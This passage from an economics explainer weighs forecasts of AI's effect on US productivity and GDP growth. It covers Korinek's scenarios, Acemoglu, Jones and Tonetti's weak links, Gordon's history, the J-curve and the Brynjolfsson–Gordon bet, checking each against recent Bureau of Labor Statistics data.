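The TFP results come from an exact solution of the model, but a version of Acemoglu's formula approximates them closely. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income is 0.6 and the productivity gain is 0.8 in logarithms, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent. This is more than twenty times the 0.66 percent that Acemoglu got from the formula with different inputs, and it covers a period less than half as long.

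In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4 percent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, and GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the final year alone. TFP grows by 7.3 percent in that year, against 1 percent without AI. The other 8 points of GDP growth come from firms adding capital, which outweighs the output lost to rising unemployment. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Adoption also speeds up towards the end, so nearly half of AI's effect on GDP arrives in the last year.

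The inputs for 2030 are assumptions. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and does a tenth of the work in them, or 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires a ninefold increase, and even the modest one requires the share to almost triple.

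Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary of the scenarios for general readers, adds that the extreme case would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case fell short of what the data already showed.

### Why large gains in capability may add little to growth

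Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, base their case for slow growth on what automation has done so far. Automation explains about half of past US growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Their estimates are still changing. They now put the gap between how fast machines and people improve at 3 points, down from 5 in the earlier abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

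They call the remaining human tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Computing is the standard example. Conversable Economist quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at around 2 percent a year over that period.

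This is good evidence that a huge improvement in a small part of the economy adds little to total output. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so by the arithmetic above, unlimited free software would raise output by 2 to 4 percent. But it is weaker evidence about AI that can do many different tasks, because computers left most human work in place. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate if AI removed the vast majority of weak links. He expects that to take a long time, partly because people still have to decide which calculations to run and which hypotheses to test.

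Projections from Jones and Tonetti's model vary widely. In an early version, AI made output just 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100, according to the blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 percent annual growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Weak links alone don't settle the question, because the results depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. Jones and Tonetti estimate that speed from data that mostly predate modern AI.

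*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also points out that their model has no digital workers. If investment could produce them, as in GATE, slow growth in human labour would hold the economy back much less.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They show that a textbook growth model can produce it with innocuous-looking numbers, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. Their objection is that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

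1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. They don't shift their money to personal services, jobs too messy to automate or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

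When tasks are complements, people spend a smaller share of their income on the ones that get cheaper. Suppose AI does tasks that make up half of all spending, and their cost falls by 99 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, those tasks shrink to 9 percent of spending. A further 10 percent fall in their cost then raises output by about 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the same fall at the start.

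Rapid progress in AI can therefore coexist with growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. If AI does tasks that account for a tenth of spending, and their cost falls by a quarter every year, AI adds nearly 3 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from the usual 2 percent to almost 5. The cost of those tasks would fall by about 94 percent in a decade, which would look explosive to people working in AI. For growth to reach double digits, AI would have to keep taking on new tasks fast enough to offset the old ones' falling share of spending.

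Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five assumptions are necessary. GATE produces growth above 30 percent without AI automating research. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15 percent even though general technological progress barely speeds up. Without the fifth assumption, though, such growth depends more on the first, because automation must spread very quickly to sustain it. The fourth matters more if weak links are common. Jones notes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but can make the harm come sooner, since someone who breaks a single link can damage the whole chain.

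### Automated research

AI could also raise growth by doing research. A digital worker in a warehouse adds one worker's output, but a better battery design can improve every battery in the world. If more AI researchers produce more ideas, doubling the inputs to the economy can more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu count these increasing returns as one of three drivers of explosive growth, along with the rapid expansion of the AI workforce and the jump in output when AI automates many tasks quickly.

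The difficulty is that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Korinek and colleagues represent this as

growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

A sustained 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent (1/2.86). In the extreme scenario, the stock grows by 2.02 percent a year by 2030 instead of 1.67 percent, but it ends up only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

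The effect is this small largely because research spending follows GDP in their model. When AI makes GDP a third larger, research also grows by a third, but AI never transforms research more than the rest of the economy. If AI instead made half of all research tasks free and researchers moved to the other half, effective research would quadruple at an elasticity of 0.5. The stock of ideas would then grow by about 6.7 percent a year at first, slowing to 3.2 percent once it was 30 percent above its old path, which would take about ten years. Over that decade, automated research would add an average of 2.7 points a year to the growth of ideas. That is a much larger effect than in any of the three scenarios, but still well short of explosive growth.

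For growth to keep accelerating, every 1 percent added to the stock of ideas would have to raise research input by more than 2.86 percent. If research follows GDP, it rises by about 1 percent and the process fades out. Advances in AI research could raise research input by more, because a better algorithm can make each AI researcher more capable and let the same chips run more of them. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of this feedback and call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They contrast it with the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which research drives explosive acceleration. More than one of Anthropic's reviewers also thought the scenarios might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

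Research also has bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues point to physical work. A drug trial or a materials test, for instance, takes time no matter how quickly an AI proposes the next one. But *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever tasks still held output back. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow for this, because new ideas in it improve all tasks together. Targeted research could make bottlenecks much shorter-lived than in the past, for example by producing robots that can do most manual work. Firms would still have to build and install those robots, so even a breakthrough in the early 2030s might do little for growth within Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years.

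## Gordon's historical case, the productivity data and the bets

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, bases his doubts about AI on the record of earlier inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 had unusually broad effects. Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed homes, factories and travel within a few generations, and many of those changes could happen only once. Computing had a narrower effect and raised productivity growth only from about 1996 to 2004.

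US labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year over the fifty years that ended in 1970, according to Gordon (2021). Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) give almost the same rate for the decade ending in 2005, after which growth fell by half. The computing boom was about as fast as the earlier one but much shorter. At 2.8 percent a year, output per hour quadruples in fifty years but rises by only 28 percent in nine. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) reports that productivity grew more slowly in the 2010s than in any other decade since the Second World War, at 1.1 percent a year in the business sector.

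Gordon applied the same comparison to AI in March 2025, telling Marketplace for *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* that "It's not going to be a revolution." He expects AI to raise productivity, but by less than electricity or computers did. Smartphones and apps arrived during two decades of modest growth, and he considers them minor next to replacing horses with trucks or trains with aeroplanes. He also doubts that AI can automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much for the whole economy, which is close to Acemoglu's reasoning.

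This history is a better argument against explosive growth than against moderately optimistic forecasts. If AI turned out to be as important as the great inventions before 1970, the precedent would imply productivity growth of about 3 percent a year, far below 30 percent. Like Jones's evidence from computers, the precedent is a weaker guide to AI that could replace people in most of their work.

The historical record doesn't favour a figure as low as Acemoglu's either. Productivity grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster during the computing boom, which Gordon considers brief, than it did afterwards. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on GDP works out at 0.11 to 0.16 points a year, around a tenth of that difference. Some of the faster growth had causes other than computing, but they would have to explain nearly all of it to close the gap.

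### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, replies that broad technologies tend to disappoint at first. Electricity took about 30 years to produce its full benefits. Many factories began by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, and the large gains came only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson examined the contrast between high hopes for AI and weak productivity statistics. They later used the term "J-curve" for the pattern in which productivity growth falls and then rises.

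The dip comes partly from how statisticians measure investment. They count software a firm buys as an investment, but they mostly don't count the hours its staff spend on retraining and new procedures. Suppose five of a law firm's 100 lawyers spend a year on this work. The firm bills 5 percent less for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. If the new procedures then let all 100 lawyers do 10 percent more than before, measured productivity rises by about 16 percent from its low point. The statistics therefore understate progress during the dip and overstate it during the recovery.

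The law firm Wilson Sonsini was in the early phase when Marketplace covered the subject in 2025. The firm had developed an AI tool to review contracts for cloud services, and a human lawyer finished each review. Its chief innovation officer, Annie Datesh, compared the tool to a new employee who slows everyone down before becoming useful.

People can use the J-curve to excuse poor results for a long time, because weak productivity growth fits both a technology that will raise productivity later and one that never will. Brynjolfsson's version is easier to test, because he expects AI to raise productivity much faster than electricity did, given that people can use it without specialised hardware or skills. But if AI needs so little preparation, the dip should also be shallow and short. It would count against him if firms that had used AI heavily for several years, and had finished reorganising,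 were still no more productive than similar firms that hadn't used it heavily.

Comparing industries is easier. EIG, a US research group, proposes checking whether productivity growth has risen more since 2020 in industries that use AI heavily, such as information, finance and professional services, than in construction, mining or restaurants. But many people in the industries that use AI heavily can also work from home. Gordon and his co-author Hassan Sayed attribute the productivity surge of 2020 and 2021 entirely to businesses whose employees could work remotely, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. In a comparison that starts in 2020, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

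### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a $400 bet on the prediction site Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely after a decade of 1.1 percent growth.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent a year from the last quarter of 2019, the bet's baseline, through the second quarter of 2026, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It then grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That brings the average so far to about 2.2 percent a year, if the bureau hasn't revised its figures for earlier years much.

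Productivity must rise by a total of 19.5 percent over the decade to average 1.8 percent growth a year. It has already risen by nearly 16 percent, so it needs to grow by only about 1.0 percent a year from here. Growth at the 1.1 percent rate of the 2010s would probably be just enough. To win the bet, Gordon now needs a recession, a large downward revision to the data or three very weak years.

However, a win for Brynjolfsson would provide little evidence about AI, as the annual figures show. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March release, and the last two rows use the September revisions.

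| Year | Labour productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +2.1% | +7.6% | +5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | +2.5% | +4.0% |
| 2023 | +2.0% | +3.1% | +1.1% |
| 2024 | +3.0% | +2.9% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | +2.1% | +2.5% | +0.4% |

Over these five years, productivity grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year, the same rate as in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The average for the bet is higher mainly because it includes the jump in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so Brynjolfsson may have won his bet because of the pandemic.

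### Why economists disagree about the recent pickup

In early 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025 and that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". A co-founder of his AI consultancy quoted the article and agreed with it in a blog post, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

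The official figures are lower than Brynjolfsson's. Average productivity was 2.1 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, down from 3.0 percent growth the year before. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it rose 2.5 percent, which is closer to his number and slightly above the previous year's 2.3 percent. Neither measure looks much like the start of a harvest. Over the latest four quarters, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

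The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points to firms shedding surplus workers. The table fits this explanation well. In 2022, hours worked rose by 4.0 percent and output by only 2.5 percent, so firms had more staff than they needed. Over the next three years they expanded output while adding few hours. Productivity grew by an average of just 1.4 percent a year from 2022 through 2025, so the strong years mostly made up for the bad one. But a catch-up of this kind should fade, so growth of 3.6 percent as late as the third quarter of 2026 counts against this explanation, though one quarter isn't enough to rule it out.

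In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) uses a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. For example, a restaurant that serves 20 percent more meals on a busy night with the same staff raises its output per hour without finding a better way to cook. Frey reports that productivity, adjusted for this effect, grew by 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025.

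He compares that with a headline figure of 1.8 percent, the annualised growth of a single quarter. The matching figure for the whole year is 2.5 percent, so the gap is larger than he suggests. But Frey describes the 0.2 percent as labour productivity, while his link leads to the bank's page on total factor productivity (TFP). If it is a TFP figure, part of the gap comes from firms giving workers more equipment, and busier staff explain less of it. The adjustment is also an estimate, since nobody directly measures how hard a country is working. The 0.2 percent figure is a good reason not to take the headline figure at face value, but it is a poor estimate of AI's contribution.

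Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a more cautious conclusion. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and find that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. But they consider large and lasting productivity effects likely, with most of the transition still ahead.

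Some of Brynjolfsson's allies could accept the Fed economists' finding. Daniel Rock, one of his co-authors on the J-curve, expects him to win the bet but thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, such as software that predicts demand or detects fraud. He thinks generative AI is still too new to appear. He may be right, but then recent productivity growth can't be used as evidence that chatbots and agents are raising productivity.

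A falling labour share is another possible sign of automation. Workers received 52.8 percent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees the longer pattern of rising output and flat hours as a possible early effect of AI. But the labour share fell that quarter because prices for business output rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent while labour costs per unit rose by 1.2 percent. That gap reflects higher profit margins, which can occur with or without automation.

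### How much AI firms use

Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2025 that only about 6 percent of US companies used generative AI. Its economist Joseph Briggs called the economy-wide effects "quite negligible" and expected them to take a couple of years to show up in federal data. By December 2026, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The two surveys may not have asked the same question, so the actual increase could be smaller.

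Use by employees is wider but often infrequent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reports early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology sector.

Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI was doing 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If it made that work 35 percent more productive, as in their modest scenario, and labour's share of income is 0.6, the formula from their model gives a TFP gain of roughly a quarter of a percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.07 points a year, which happens to match Acemoglu's annual figure. This result supports the Fed economists' reading of the past but only weakly supports Acemoglu's forecast, because he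 expects the same pace for ten years and adoption is still rising.

### What the data could detect

An effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to detect in national productivity statistics. Suppose growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons. The error in average growth over n years is then 1/√n points, so reducing it to half the size of the effect would take about 800 years of data. Growth varied by more than one point from 2021 to 2025.

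Revisions to the productivity data are larger than the effect Acemoglu expects from AI. The bureau first reported growth of 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then cut the figure to 1.8 percent by May and 1.6 percent by September. In March it raised its estimate for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points, about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year. Testing his estimate therefore requires measuring its inputs: which tasks firms hand to AI, how much they save and what the change costs them.

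A boost of 1.4 percentage points a year, like the one from computing, would be much easier to detect. If productivity growth varied as much as it did from 2021 to 2025, detecting the boost would take about six years, or longer if the variation came in multi-year swings. The statistics would show only that productivity growth had increased, so separating AI from other causes would still require evidence on which firms and tasks had improved.

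Double-digit growth would be obvious within a year or two, though a recovery from a deep recession can also produce it briefly.

### The survey and the bet against 15 percent growth

Most economists expect AI to raise productivity by more than Acemoglu estimates, but not enough to cause a boom. In Indeed Hiring Lab's survey, nearly all the economists expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years, but 70 percent expected only a modest to moderate boost and 4 percent expected a transformative one.

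In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, Ezra Karger and co-authors (2026) asked economists for numerical forecasts. The median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. Business output has grown at the same rate since late 2019, so the typical respondent expected little change. The median is a poor guide to the economists' views on explosive growth, though, because they gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance, and the median would be the same whether growth in that case reached 5 percent or 50. For someone confident of rapid progress, the economists' forecast for that case is more relevant than the 2.5 percent.

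Benjamin Moll has bet against annual growth of 15 percent in US GDP per person by 2033. He could win even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the final year. If the population grew by half a percent that year, GDP per person would grow by 14.8 percent.

Moll could also win the bet even if his published forecast proved wrong. He and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and growth of 12 percent would refute that without reaching the bet's threshold. A win for Moll would rule out the fastest forecasts for the period, such as the default path of Epoch AI's model, where growth is well above 15 percent before 2030. But it would not show that Acemoglu was right. If AI raised US growth to 5 percent a year for the rest of the decade, Moll and Brynjolfsson would probably both win their bets, and Acemoglu's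 estimate would be far too low.
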